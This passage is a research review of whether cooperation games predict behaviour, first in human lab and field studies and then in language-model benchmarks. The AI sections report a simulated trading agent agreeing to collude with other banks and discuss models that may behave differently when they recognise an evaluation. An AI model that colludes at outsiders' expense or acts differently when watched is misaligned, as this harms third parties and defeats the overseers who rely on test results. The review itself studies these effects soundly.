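In *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal About the Real World?* (2007), the economists Levitt and List built a model in which people's choices depend on more than the money at stake. Players know that a researcher will look at their decisions, and may behave better than they would unobserved. They also bring habits and beliefs that experimenters cannot control, unlike the payoffs and instructions. People who volunteer for experiments may differ from those whose behaviour the researcher wants to understand. In the model, money also weighs more heavily against morality as the stakes rise. According to Chicago Booth's *The Science of Economics*, Levitt and List therefore expected experiments to overstate altruism, because laboratories usually pay small sums.

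Later experiments confirm that such details can matter. In *Exploring the Effects of Working for Endowments on Behaviour in Standard Economic Games* (2011), Harrison and El Mouden made some players earn their money, either by the dull job of filling boxes with pipette tips or by holding a painful squat. Earning the money made no difference to how much 90 people gave to charity in a Dictator Game. In a Public Goods Game with 72 players, those who had filled boxes contributed less than those who had squatted, but only among players who had never heard of game theory.

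The rules can also make two groups of people look more different than they are. In the London version of the Public Goods Game, 21% of participants paid in nothing and 21% paid in everything. *An experimental look at trust, bargaining, and public goods in fishing communities* (Rojas, Cinner and colleagues, 2021) reports that only about 4% of Chilean fishers paid in nothing and 41% paid in everything. But the Chileans played in groups of three, so they got back two thirds of each unit they contributed, rather than half, and lost less by cooperating.

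These doubts mostly concern how much people give on average. If the laboratory made everyone £2 more generous than usual, game scores would still rank people correctly and so predict who is generous elsewhere. They would stop doing so only if the laboratory affected some people more than others, for instance if only selfish people behaved differently when watched.

The economist Colin Camerer replied to Levitt and List in 2011, as Kremer (2024) recounts in *Generalizing from Lab Experiments*. Camerer argued that most experiments aim to show how behaviour depends on incentives, rules and information, and need not match any particular setting outside the laboratory. He also argued that where experimenters had closely matched the laboratory to the field, there was no replicated evidence that the results failed to carry over. His first argument offers little support for using a game to identify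 cooperative people, because that requires a person's choices in the game to match their choices elsewhere.

### Five requests outside a London laboratory

Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez looked for that match more systematically than earlier researchers had. They recruited 363 people, mostly current and former students, for three sessions in a single week at the London School of Economics. In the first session, participants rated how often they had done each of 20 good deeds, such as carrying a stranger's belongings. In the second, they played each of seven versions of the four games once, with anonymous partners. In the third, they did an unrelated task, collected £30 in notes and coins, and left the laboratory about three minutes apart. Outside, a research assistant approached each of them and made one of five requests.

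| Request | Participants | Share who helped or gave |
|---|---|---|
| Carry two large, light boxes to the basement | 50 | 88% |
| Lend a phone for a short call | 44 | 70% |
| Give to a children's charity | 59 | 58% |
| Give to an environmental charity | 73 | 33% |
| Give to the laboratory's research fund | 48 | 50% |

The study compared eight kinds of game decision with six measures from the requests, one for each request and one that pooled the three requests for money. Of the 48 correlations, one was statistically significant at the 5% level, fewer than the two or three expected by chance. The significant correlation was between sending money in the Trust Game and giving to the children's charity, and Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez thought it was probably spurious. Game decisions predicted people's self-reported past good deeds only slightly better, with no correlation above 0.2.

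Two thirds of the correlations between participants' decisions in different games were significant, so people who were generous in one game tended to be generous in others. This consistency did not extend to their behavior outside the laboratory.

The experiment had weaknesses as a test of any single pair of behaviours. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be statistically significant, and some of the game decisions came from only half the participants. Almost everyone agreed to carry the boxes, which left little variation for a game to predict. The requests were for favours and donations, and none involved two people doing something together that would benefit both, so the experiment measured kindness to strangers more than cooperation.

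The average across all the pairs is more informative than the individual tests, and it was close to zero, at 0.03 according to *Variability in repeated economic games* (Safra, Lettinga and colleagues, 2022). The published version of the paper, *On the external validity of social preference games* (Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez, 2019), also includes a meta-analysis of earlier research. *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field* (Wang and Navarro-Martinez, 2023) reports that the average correlation between games and field behaviour in that meta-analysis was 0.14, and that 39.7% of the correlations were significant.

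A correlation of 0.14 means that game choices account for about 2% of the variation in field behaviour. Suppose an employer used a game to pick the more cooperative half of a group of applicants. If game scores and field behaviour both follow a bell curve, about 54 or 55 of every 100 people picked would also be in the more cooperative half outside the game, compared with 50 if the employer picked at random. The true correlation may be lower, because journals are more likely to publish studies that find a link than studies that don't.

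Individual studies also disagree a good deal, which the average does not show. The 2015 paper sorts 26 earlier studies that compared the same people's behaviour in the laboratory and outside it. Seven found significant correlations, five found none and fourteen had mixed results. Sorting the studies involves judgement. Benz and Meier compared donations in an experiment with donations outside it. Harrison and El Mouden cite their work as evidence that people decide similarly in the two settings, but Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez count it as mixed.

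### Nets, forests and rice

Some of the positive results come from places where people depend on a shared resource. Harrison and El Mouden describe two, including a study by Fehr and Leibbrandt, who had Brazilian fishermen play a public goods game and then looked at their nets. Those who had contributed more used nets with larger holes, which presumably let young fish escape and breed. The measure is a good one because a fisherman chooses his net for his own purposes and catches less every time he uses one with larger holes.

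Rustagi and colleagues compared groups that manage forests in Ethiopia. They used a game to identify conditional cooperators, people who contribute if others do. Groups with more conditional cooperators managed their forests more successfully. Even if a group's average play predicts its success, an individual's play could be a poor guide to how that person behaves in the forest. The causation might also run the other way, with successful management teaching people to cooperate conditionally.

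Harrison and El Mouden contrast these studies with a third, in which Lamba found that Indian villagers' behaviour in a public goods game did not predict whether they would exploit a real and valuable public good. So a game can fail to predict how people treat a shared resource even when it closely resembles the real situation.

Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016), in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, adapted the game for the Agta, hunter-gatherers in the Philippines. The Agta share food with neighbours they know well, so an anonymous game would have been strange to them. In the Sharing Game, each player saw a photograph of themselves beside photographs of up to ten campmates. Players received one fewer token than there were photographs, each worth 125 grams of rice, and placed each token on their own picture or a campmate's. In the Taking Game, the rice began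 on the campmates' pictures and players could move it to their own. This game imitates "demand sharing", in which people take food from those who have it and the owners put up with it.

The researchers also spent a total of 103 days in six camps asking households who had given them food and whom they had fed. Households tended to feed those who fed them in three of the camps, but the researchers found no significant reciprocity in the other three. In the Sharing Game, players from the reciprocal camps kept 68.2% of the rice, compared with 90.5% for players from the other camps. In the Taking Game, players from the reciprocal camps took 66.5% of the rice, compared with 87.9% for the others.

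The differences are large, but they come from comparing three camps with three others. The researchers counted each of the 131 players separately in their statistical test, although people in the same camp played alike. Across all 18 camps where the team ran the games, 43% of the variation in how much people kept was between camps. The reciprocal camps were also twice as big, averaging about 17 families rather than 8. The researchers did not compare each player's choices with that player's own food-sharing, so the results don't show whether the people who were most generous in the games were also the most generous with food.

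In a separate analysis of 11 camps, players gave more where the same people stayed together, which may explain why the camps differed. The estimated difference in giving between a camp whose membership never changed and one whose membership changed completely was 68 percentage points. The game used their neighbours' faces, and the Agta seem to have played it with the prospect of meeting again in mind.

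### More cooperation in the game, less sustainable fishing

Basing a game on players' everyday work does not guarantee that their choices in it will match their behaviour outside it. Gehrig, Schlüter and Hammerstein (2019), in *Sociocultural heterogeneity in a common pool resource dilemma*, recruited 108 fishermen from two neighbouring villages in Zanzibar, Chwaka and Marumbi, and presented the game as fishing. In each of 12 rounds, four players chose a fishing effort from 1 to 8. More effort raised a player's own earnings but lowered a return that all four shared. If everyone had chosen the maximum effort, the group would have reached 20% efficiency, where 100% is the best joint result.

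Groups from Chwaka reached 61% and groups from Marumbi 45%, yet earlier research describes Chwaka's fishing as less sustainable. Chwaka's fishermen often work with nets in crews of up to 20 unrelated men and sell their catch at one of the island's largest fish markets. In Marumbi, two or three relatives typically fish together with traditional gear. Gehrig and colleagues suggest that trade and large crews have accustomed the men of Chwaka to cooperating beyond the family, and that they treated the game as a matter of business rather than conservation. They also considered whether people in Chwaka care more about the fish but lack the money or knowledge to use better gear. Survey answers about sustainability count against that explanation, because they had no significant relation to choices in the game.

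The game may therefore have measured a different kind of cooperation. Twenty men hauling in a net are cooperating with one another, even if they leave fewer fish for everybody else in the bay. If the researchers had compared game scores with the size of fishing crews rather than the sustainability of fishing, the game would have seemed to predict cooperation. But that match would be limited evidence for the game, because two villages differ in many ways and a game score would probably line up with one of those differences by chance. Gehrig and colleagues call their causal explanation speculative.

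The Zanzibar result is compatible with the one from Brazil. The Brazilian study found that individuals who cooperated more in the game used less harmful nets, while the Zanzibar study compared villages. Within Chwaka, the most cooperative players could still be the most careful fishermen, even if the village as a whole fishes less sustainably than its neighbour.

### How much of the weak link is noise?

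A single game and a single request for help each provide only one observation of a person's behavior. Someone who is usually generous may be tired during the game, or late for a train when the research assistant asks for help. Even if some people are consistently more cooperative than others, chance events like these will weaken the correlation between the two measures.

Psychologists have a formula for the size of this effect, which they call attenuation. The reliability of a measure is the share of the variation in its scores that comes from steady differences between people, with the rest coming from noise. A measure with a reliability of 1 would put people in the same order each time. If the noise in the game has nothing to do with the noise in the field, then:

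observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the field measure)

A correlation compares how much two measures vary together with how much each varies on its own. Independent noise increases how much each measure varies but not how much they vary together, so it shrinks the correlation. If the true correlation is 0.4, and the reliability is 0.5 for the game and 0.4 for the field measure, researchers would expect to observe a correlation of 0.4 × √(0.5 × 0.4), or about 0.18, which is not far from the average in the meta-analysis.

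Researchers can reduce the noise by observing people more often. Averaging each person's results over seven occasions raises the game's reliability from 0.5 to about 0.88, provided that the noise on each occasion is independent. Averaging 14 days of field behaviour raises the reliability of the field measure from 0.4 to about 0.90. With no change in the people themselves, the expected correlation between the two measures doubles to 0.36.

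Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, recorded people's everyday prosocial behaviour for 14 days and had them play three games on seven occasions. The games correlated weakly with single acts, but predicted behaviour much better as the researchers combined more acts and more rounds. Measurement error therefore explains at least part of the weak link in earlier studies.

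Safra and colleagues tested one source of the noise. They planned for 275 people in Britain to play 16 trust games with computer-controlled partners in each of ten sessions over three weeks. People's answers to a questionnaire about trust were stable over that time, but their decisions in the games were not. Average play over all the sessions was significantly related to the questionnaire answers, as the team had expected. Play in the first session was too, although the team had expected a weak match or none. Averaging was therefore not needed to find a link, but the link was with what people said about their trust in others, not with how they acted outside the games.

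Attenuation may partly explain why the average correlation is only 0.14. With the reliabilities in the example, an observed 0.14 corresponds to a true correlation of about 0.31, but the London experiment's 0.03 would rise only to 0.07. The formula also assumes that the noise is random. If people give more in a laboratory because a researcher is watching, and some care more about being watched than others, repeating the game will make their scores more reliable without removing the effect of that concern. Random noise could make a real difference between Chwaka and Marumbi harder to detect, but it would not systematically reverse it.

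The correction also doesn't help anyone who has to judge a person from one game. In the example, the true correlation of 0.4 is between people's steady tendency to cooperate in games and their steady tendency to cooperate elsewhere. For an employer who has seen an applicant play once and wants to predict whether the applicant will help a colleague on a particular day, the relevant correlation is still 0.18.

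### Games made for a question

Anthropologists who use games in their fieldwork have drawn a different lesson from the poor results. In *Preferences and constraints*, Pisor, Gervais and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should design each game for a particular question and population, instead of using familiar games merely because they are standard. One purpose they identify is to learn what people would do if nobody could see them or hold them to their obligations. An anonymous game with the experimenter's money suits this purpose. Its results need not match everyday behaviour, which is subject to the pressures that the game removes. Someone who gives little in such a game may share at home because the neighbours expect it.

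Other researchers want to know how people behave with those pressures in place, so an anonymous game is a poor choice for them. Gervais designed games for a Fijian island in which players saw photographs of people from their own community and could give them coins, take coins from them or pay to reduce their winnings. Players said they wanted to help the weak and punish "moneyheads". In interviews afterwards, they were two to three times as likely as people who had played anonymous games in neighbouring communities to connect the games with daily life. They were also more generous and more punitive than people are in games with anonymous recipients.

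Games can also separate motives that are hard to tell apart by observation. The Tsimane', an indigenous people of Bolivia, seldom deal with other ethnic groups and often report discrimination when they do, so an observer might attribute their distance from outsiders to discrimination alone. Pisor and Gurven gave Tsimane' players coins to allocate among strangers from their own group and others. Players were 60% less likely to give a coin to someone from a group they believed had good access to markets, and many said afterwards that they preferred to give to whoever needed it more.

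Pisor and colleagues are right that a game can be useful without predicting behaviour elsewhere. But a researcher who decides only afterwards whether a game measured real relationships or private preferences can explain away any result, by choosing relationships if play matches everyday behaviour and preferences if it doesn't. Pisor and colleagues' advice is therefore most useful to researchers who specify their question, and the behaviour that would count as a match, before anyone plays.

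### What separates the studies that found a link

The best evidence concerns how closely the game resembles the behaviour outside the laboratory. In *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez kept the field situation the same and changed the game. Participants came to a Spanish university laboratory to play a version of the Dictator Game. A few days later they returned for unrelated tasks, received €15 in cash and walked out across a square where a woman was collecting for a charity. Across three experiments, the researchers made the game more like this encounter by replacing the student recipient with one in real need, having players earn the money they divided, and replacing anonymous giving with a face-to-face request.

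The correlation between the game and the donation rose sharply as they added these elements. A few weeks later, the same participants received an email with a link to information about volunteering. The changes did not make the game any better at predicting who followed the link. A game that closely resembles a request for money can therefore predict how people respond to one without revealing much about their willingness to help in other ways.

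Resemblance also helps to explain the Agta result, where players divided rice among the people with whom they actually share food. But the villagers in India and the fishermen in Zanzibar show that it cannot be the whole explanation. Gehrig and colleagues point out that among forest users in Ethiopia and fishers in Chile and Mexico, more cooperative play has been associated with more active management of a resource. The fishermen in Zanzibar had little experience of managing their fishery together. Perhaps people who are in the habit of conserving a resource bring that habit to a game about a shared one, while people without it play the game as they would do business.

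The studies also differ in what they measured outside the laboratory. A net affects every catch, the state of a forest reflects many people's conduct over a long time, and the Agta reported on their meals day after day. The London participants had one chance to lend a phone. The longer records contain less noise, so by the formula for attenuation their correlations should be stronger. The comparisons in Ethiopia and the Philippines were also between groups, which averages out much of the variation between individuals. They give more support for using a game to compare communities than for using it to choose between two people.

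Some of the difference may come from how researchers report their results. Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez complain that most earlier studies compared one game with one behaviour. They tested 48 pairs and reported them all. If they had published only the Trust Game and the children's charity, which had a correlation of 0.54, their study would have been among the strongest positive results in the field. In *Searching for the external validity of social preference games*, Navarro-Martinez and Pirla (2025) have since used experts' views to compile a guide to field settings for these games. If researchers choose their pairs from such a guide before collecting data, they will be less able to select whichever pair happens to correlate.

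## Do language models' choices in games tell us how they will act in other tasks?

Among people, choices in games predict behaviour elsewhere only weakly, and mostly where the game closely resembles the other situation. Researchers now test language models with the same games. A model has probably been trained on a great deal of writing about the Prisoner's Dilemma, far more than most people have read, and its choice may depend on details of wording that a person would hardly notice.

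### From a prompt to a cooperation rate

To test a language model, an experimenter writes a prompt that gives the game's rules, payoffs and possible moves, and may also tell the model what to aim for. A small program called a parser then searches the reply for a move, and the researchers count the cooperative moves. If the game has several rounds, each new prompt has to include a record of the earlier rounds. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026), a model plays ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against another model or against one of four fixed strategies: tit-for-tat, random play, constant cooperation and constant defection. The researchers run each condition 30 times.

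Some researchers don't use a parser. In *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment*, Saponara, Abels and colleagues (2026) used the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to take 75% of a growing pot, which ends the game, or pass. The researchers labelled these moves X and Y and measured the probability that the model gave to each letter as the start of its answer.

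*CoopEval* is a good current example of the usual method. It tests six models from 2024 and 2025 in four games, using prompts that instruct each model to maximise its own points. The games are a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, a three-player Public Goods Game, a Trust Game in which both players move at once, and the Traveler's Dilemma. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a price from $2 to $5. Both receive the lower price, but if the prices differ, the player who named the lower one gets $2 more and the other gets $2 less. Each player therefore has a reason to undercut the other slightly, and if both follow this reasoning to the end, they name $2, when they could have had $5 each. The models played every possible match-up three times, producing more than 50,000 decisions.

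The models nearly always defected when they played each game once, except for GPT-4o, the oldest. It cooperated about half the time, though it contributed in only about a fifth of its Public Goods Games. The researchers then added mechanisms that can make cooperation worthwhile. In the table below, 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column gives the average after 1,000 steps of simulated selection, in which models with higher payoffs became more common.

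| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Average payoff | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | Further rounds with the same co-player | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, short record | A new co-player each round, whose recent games are visible | 0.32 | not computed |
| Reputation, long record | The same, plus the recent games of earlier co-players | 0.23 | not computed |
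| Mediation | A third party that can move for the players | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | Binding payments between players | 0.80 | 1.00 |

A mediator moves on behalf of anyone who delegates to it, following a plan that all the players know. It might cooperate only if both players delegate, much as Ruth and Daniel's contract took effect only if both signed. *CoopEval* uses "contract" to mean a set of payments. If anyone who defects in its Prisoner's Dilemma must pay the other player 2 points, for instance, a player ends up with 2 points by cooperating and 1 by defecting, whatever the other does. The models propose the mediators and contracts themselves and vote on them.

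The theory doesn't explain the large differences between mechanisms. *CoopEval* proves that repetition, the long reputation record, mediation and contracts can each sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. With repetition, the chance of another round is 0.8, and 0.5 is enough to sustain cooperation in this Prisoner's Dilemma, as it is with the traditional payoffs. Yet the models reached 59% of the possible gain with repetition and only 23% with the long reputation record. They also cooperated less with a partner who had cooperated in the previous round than with one who had no record.

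### When the recorded moves are not the model's

The accuracy of such figures depends on correctly converting each model's reply into a move. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) re-examined the raw transcripts behind the first release of their benchmark and withdrew several of its findings. Seven models had played 1,855 games across a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a bluffing game, two word games and an auction.

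The researchers had limited each reply to 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words). Models that reason at length before they answer often reached the limit before writing any visible text. The parser recorded a default move for each empty reply instead of reporting an error, and in the Prisoner's Dilemma the default was defection. Of the 1,920 moves recorded for one model, Kimi K2, 1,498 were empty replies. Its opponents mostly cooperated, so defecting by failing to answer worked very well, and the first release credited the model with "strategic defection timing". Cooperation across all the models seemed to fall to 76% during the game when the empty replies were counted, but stayed between 89% and 95% when they were excluded.

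In the auction, a model that gave no usable answer was assigned a default bid of half what the item was worth to it, which happens to be the equilibrium bid. Kimi K2 gave no usable answer in 88.8% of its auction moves, so the default bids made it look like an expert player.

The bluffing game also had the wrong benchmark at first. Each player draws a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and decides how high the other player's claim must be to challenge it. A challenger gains 4 points for catching a bluff and loses 2 for challenging an honest claim. The first release compared the models with an equilibrium bluff rate of 0.340, calculated from payoffs that the program had never used. Pechon-Elkins and Chun have since solved the game as the models played it. In their equilibrium, a player with a 1 claims 5 or 6 with equal probability, a player with a 2 claims 3 or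 4, and players with higher numbers tell the truth.

A claim of 6 shows why this is stable. The chance that a player draws a 1 and claims 6 is 1/12, and the chance of an honest 6 is 1/6, so a third of all such claims are bluffs. A challenger gains 4 a third of the time and loses 2 otherwise, which averages zero, so challenging is no better or worse than staying silent. Players bluff with two of the three lowest numbers, so the bluff rate among players with a 3 or less, which the benchmark measured, should be 2/3. The rate over all six numbers is 1/3.

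A wrong target and a faulty record made the first release appear to confirm the theory precisely. It reported that the models' bluffing rate converged to within 4% of the target. The recorded rate drifted to 0.344 by the last rounds, largely because empty replies were recorded as a claim of 1, which can never be a bluff. Among real replies, the rate varied between 0.48 and 0.64.

The audit also removed the first release's main finding, a correlation of −0.95 between skill at bluffing and skill at one of the word games. Only four models had enough valid replies in both games. The correlation across those four was −0.36, and with so few models even a perfect correlation could not have been statistically significant.

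Researchers can fix all these faults. They can allow longer replies, record an empty reply as missing, solve the game that the program actually runs, and test more models. Pechon-Elkins and Chun found the errors because they had kept the transcripts, which they have published.

### Simple scenarios

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, Cecilia Tilli of the Cooperative AI Foundation raises doubts about games that would remain even if a test were flawless. She argues that games are too simple, that models react to the games' wording and have seen the famous ones in training, that a model may cooperate only because it pursues its goal weakly, and that it may recognise the test. She proposes measuring separate properties of agents instead.

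*CoopEval* gives some support to the criticism that these games are too simple. In the single-shot games, without a mechanism, five of the six models behave almost identically. Once the models can make contracts, their average payoffs range from 0.45 for GPT-4o to 1.14 for the version of Gemini 3 Flash that answers without reasoning first. (A score can exceed 1 because contracts move points between players.) The same version of Gemini came last with both kinds of reputation record, although the margins of error there are wide. Nobody could have predicted these differences from the single-shot games. But the weakest player in those games, GPT-4o, also earned the least with repetition, mediation and contracts.

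Tilli also notes that adding detail to a scenario makes it hard to tell whether a model is uncooperative or merely confused. *CoopEval* included the Stag Hunt as a check. In that game, contracts were the only mechanism that failed to produce cooperation for GPT-4o and the small model Qwen3-30B, perhaps because these models had trouble reasoning about contracts. Some models misunderstood even the Centipede Game. When Saponara and colleagues gave eight models the comprehension test that human players had taken, most passed more than 97% of the time, but three passed less than 23%. A researcher who looked only at their moves could mistake confusion about the rules for a social preference.

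### The wording of the game

Pechon-Elkins and Chun tested how much wording matters by describing the bluffing game to two models as a story about claims and challenges, as a formal mechanism, and as a bare list of payoffs. Each model played each version against itself ten times. The bluff rates are again for players with a 3 or less.

| Model | Story | Formal description | Bare payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
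| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.65 |

The first release also wrongly reported no bluffing in the two reworded versions, because the analysis program looked for the moves in a field that those versions left empty, and entered zero. The corrected result shows that rewording can leave one model's play steady and change another's completely. It is unclear which change of wording was responsible, because only the story version used the word "bluff" and gave a worked example, while the other two reminded players in every round which claims they could make.

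Payoff tables seem to make models act more selfishly. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) presented 14 models with realistic scenarios based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken, with and without explicit payoffs. With payoffs, the models chose the Nash equilibrium action 7.7 percentage points more often and the action best for joint welfare 10.6 points less often. In 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas with no story, they defected, which is the equilibrium action, about 91% of the time. A test that shows only a payoff table may therefore underestimate how often a model would cooperate in a situation described in words.

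The effect also appears in longer tasks. *A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) studied a simulated trading agent whose counterparts at other banks invited it to collude, which is cooperation at the expense of outsiders. In a chat-only test, the agent agreed in 20% of cases when the counterpart at one bank used neutral language and in 80% when that counterpart spoke in terms of losses. It went along with the plan less often in its trades, in 5% of cases with neutral language and 25% with loss language. When only the management's memo used loss language, the difference was smaller, 20% compared with 9%, and may have been chance. A researcher who wanted to forecast collusion would therefore need to know how the other banks will phrase their offers.

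The evidence on whether payoffs affect models' cooperation is mixed. Doubling every payoff in a game leaves its equilibria unchanged, so it should not affect a player who reasons only from the payoffs. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that, in 12,000 pairings across five languages, the scale changed how often models cooperated, by amounts that varied with the model and the language. But *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that its models' cooperation was robust to the exact payoffs. That study told each model how similar its co-player was, and the models cooperated less when the prompt expressed the same information as a degree of difference, such as "20% different" instead of "80% similar".

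Saponara and colleagues found more stability. Most of their models played the Centipede Game in much the same way whether the prompt cast them as a participant or as an expert predicting what a participant would do. Play depended more on the model than on the prompt. Sensitivity to wording therefore differs between models, and researchers have to measure it for each one. It may also increase when models play each other, because a wording change that alters an early move can also change the other player's reply. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* proposes measuring this increase as the effect of a wording change when two models play each other minus its effect when one model plays a fixed strategy.

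### Famous games in the training data

A model trained on hundreds of accounts of the Prisoner's Dilemma could produce the textbook answer without using the payoffs it is given. *CoopEval* found that the models it tested did best in this game, and suggests that this may be because the game is simple or because it appears often in the training data.

Researchers can test whether a model is calculating or relying on memory by changing a game so that the familiar answer is wrong. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) uses four versions of each game. The first is the standard one, the second has a new story and new names for the moves, and the third also changes the numbers. In the fourth, the payoffs no longer reward the behaviour recorded in studies of human players. In the repeated dilemma, for example, pure self-interest now leads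 both players to cooperate. In the Ultimatum Game, a player who rejects an offer receives 40 points, so a player who calculates should reject an offer of 37, while one who remembers how people usually play might accept it as nearly fair. The researchers also ask each model, in a separate conversation, whether it can name the game from its instructions.

However, naming the game seems to have had little influence on four open models, which anyone can download. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) compares prompts that name the Prisoner's Dilemma with prompts that leave out hints. The smallest model cooperated 2% of the time with the name and 3% without hints. Two larger models cooperated every time in both versions, and the fourth fell from 100% with the name to 91% without hints. But these rates were close to 0 or 100%, which left little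 room for a change, and a model may recognise the game from its payoffs alone. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) make the same point about historical events in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*: models can often infer the event from a prompt that omits the identifying details. Changing the payoffs is therefore a better test than removing the name, because recognising the game doesn't help a model that relies on the standard answer.

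### Goodwill or habit

Tilli's worry about goals is that a model may cooperate because it is bad at pursuing its own interest, in which case a more capable successor would stop. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) examined this with a collective-risk dilemma, in which players pay into a common fund and may all lose what they have left if the fund falls short of a target. Players have more reason to pay when the risk of loss is higher. Most of the models contributed roughly their fair share at every level of risk, even when there was no risk and paying gained them nothing. In a separate conversation, the researchers asked which of two choices was more profitable. Several models ranked the choices correctly and changed the ranking as the risk changed, but kept paying the same amount in the game.

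The contributions look generous, but a fixed habit is a poor guide to what a model will do under different incentives. *CoopEval* reports a similar case, in which GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one move was better whatever the others did, but then chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

The newer models' behavior in *CoopEval* is evidence against Tilli's claim that current models are not very strategic. They defected in the single-shot games, cooperated when a contract or mediator made it profitable, and in both cases mostly gave their own payoff as the reason. But their response to reputation doesn't fit this account. They cooperated more when the researchers reduced the chance of future rounds, which should have weakened the incentive to protect a reputation. With ordinary repetition, changing that chance made no difference, but this is less puzzling because the researchers tried 0.7,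 0.8 and 0.9, all above the 0.5 that steady cooperation requires.

These models were told to maximise their points, which may explain much of their selfishness. In *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026), groups of copies of one model decided how much of 20 tokens to contribute, at first without a manager or any communication. The cooperation rate was 100% for Claude, 96% for Gemini, 64% for DeepSeek, 16% for Grok and 0% for Qwen. Claude could count as fully cooperative even though it contributed an average of 10 tokens, half of what it had. The two studies used different rules and gave the models different partners, so neither refutes the other. But someone who had read only *CoopEval* would have expected Claude and Gemini to contribute nothing.

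### Recognising the test

Tilli's last doubt is that models sometimes behave differently when they recognise an evaluation, and that a staged dilemma unlike any job a model normally does is easy to recognise. No published experiment seems to isolate this effect in game prompts. Saponara and colleagues told their models in both versions of the prompt that a behavioural experiment was under way, so the stability they found is not evidence of how a model acts when it believes the situation is real. Asking a model to name the game, as the benchmark of altered payoffs does, shows whether it knows the Prisoner's Dilemma, but a model could know the game and take the stakes to be real, or fail to name it and still suspect a test.

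The experiment would be hard to design. A researcher could hide a Prisoner's Dilemma in ordinary emails about a delivery and compare the model's choices with its choices when the game is presented openly. But the emails would also change the wording, which can alter a model's choices by itself. To separate the effect of hiding the game from the effect of the wording, the researcher would need several disguised and several open versions, and an independent measure of whether the model took each one for a test. Until someone does this, cooperation in an obvious game is weak evidence of how a model will act in other tasks if it has some reason to look good when watched.

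### What better experiments can mend

Wu and colleagues, writing about simulations of human society, distinguish "usage problems", which come from how researchers apply language models, from "boundary problems", which lie in the models themselves. The distinction is also useful for games. Empty replies, miscalculated equilibria and reliance on a single prompt are all usage problems. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) varies the description of the game and the format of the record of play to see whether a result holds.

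Testing a model with several wordings of a prompt shows how much the result depends on the wording, but not which wording is closest to the task the model will eventually face. The choice hardly matters for Claude Haiku in the bluffing game, but for GPT-4o-mini it determines whether the forecast is 8% or 67%. With human players, researchers can average out a bad day by testing people on several occasions. Running hundreds more games with GPT-4o-mini would make each of its two rates more precise without bringing them closer together.

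Some models may have no stable disposition for a game to measure. Saponara and colleagues gave language models a standard psychological test of how much a person values other people's gains relative to their own. The results depended on the type of prompt and the order of the options, and the researchers concluded that the results reflected the task more than any stable social preference. If they are right, a game score describes how a model behaves with a particular prompt. It can still be useful to someone who will deploy the model with a similar prompt for a similar purpose.

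The main limit that Wu and colleagues discuss is that language models tend to act like an average person, and so understate how much people differ. This is a serious defect when models stand in for human players. In one version of the Centipede Game, a player who tossed a coin at each turn came closer to the human results than six of the eight models did, even after the researchers had instructed the models to adopt the social preferences of real participants. The lack of variety matters less for predicting what a single model will do, and consistent behaviour might even make that easier.

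### Comparing games with other tasks

The most direct test is to give the same models both games and practical work and see whether the scores agree. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) did this with open models and found that their profiles from behavioural games predicted how well teams of them performed scientific work. This is the most relevant evidence so far in favour of games. The tasks were synthetic, though, and the paper claims only that models which free-ride in games "may" do the same in real systems. Team performance also depends on ability as well as cooperation. A capable model is likely to do well both in a game that requires planning and in a scientific task, so the result supports games as tests of cooperation only to the extent that it holds among models of equal ability.

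Other researchers train models on games to see whether the models improve at other tasks. One such paper, *GIFT* (2026), cites earlier work in which playing against other models improved reasoning and strategic adaptation, but criticises that work for using too few kinds of game and for analysing too little how training on several tasks at once works. Such improvement would show that games can teach general skills, but not that a model's choice between cooperating and defecting carries over to other tasks, since a model could learn to plan better and use that skill to exploit its partners.

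Few studies compare language models' choices in games with their actions in other tasks, partly because there are few multi-agent benchmarks to use for the comparison. In April 2026 the *CoopEval* researchers identified only two benchmarks for systems of several agents among the hundreds that three popular leaderboards track.

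## What would a better test environment have to provide, and can a game provide it?

AI researchers have proposed two short lists of requirements for a benchmark for cooperation, and an older argument in psychology about how to choose experimental situations adds several more. Diplomacy, the board game of alliances, is a good game to check against these requirements because one team changed its rules to make it a better test of cooperation.

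### What AI researchers have asked for

Dafoe and colleagues wanted environments in which cooperative abilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". If cooperation isn't crucial, an agent can earn a high score by working alone. If it is trivial, almost every agent succeeds and researchers can't use the scores to distinguish them. The Maximizing Difference game is close to trivial in this sense, since 89% of the Dutch players cooperated in it. An agent must also be able to learn from its results which behaviour worked, or training in the environment won't improve it. Finally, researchers need to measure cooperation to compare how well two agents cooperate.

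The abilities they meant are understanding other agents, communicating with them, making commitments that others can rely on, and building institutions such as norms and laws. A single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma without messages gives players no way to do the last three.

Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues (2023), in *Welfare Diplomacy*, set three criteria for a benchmark of cooperative ability:

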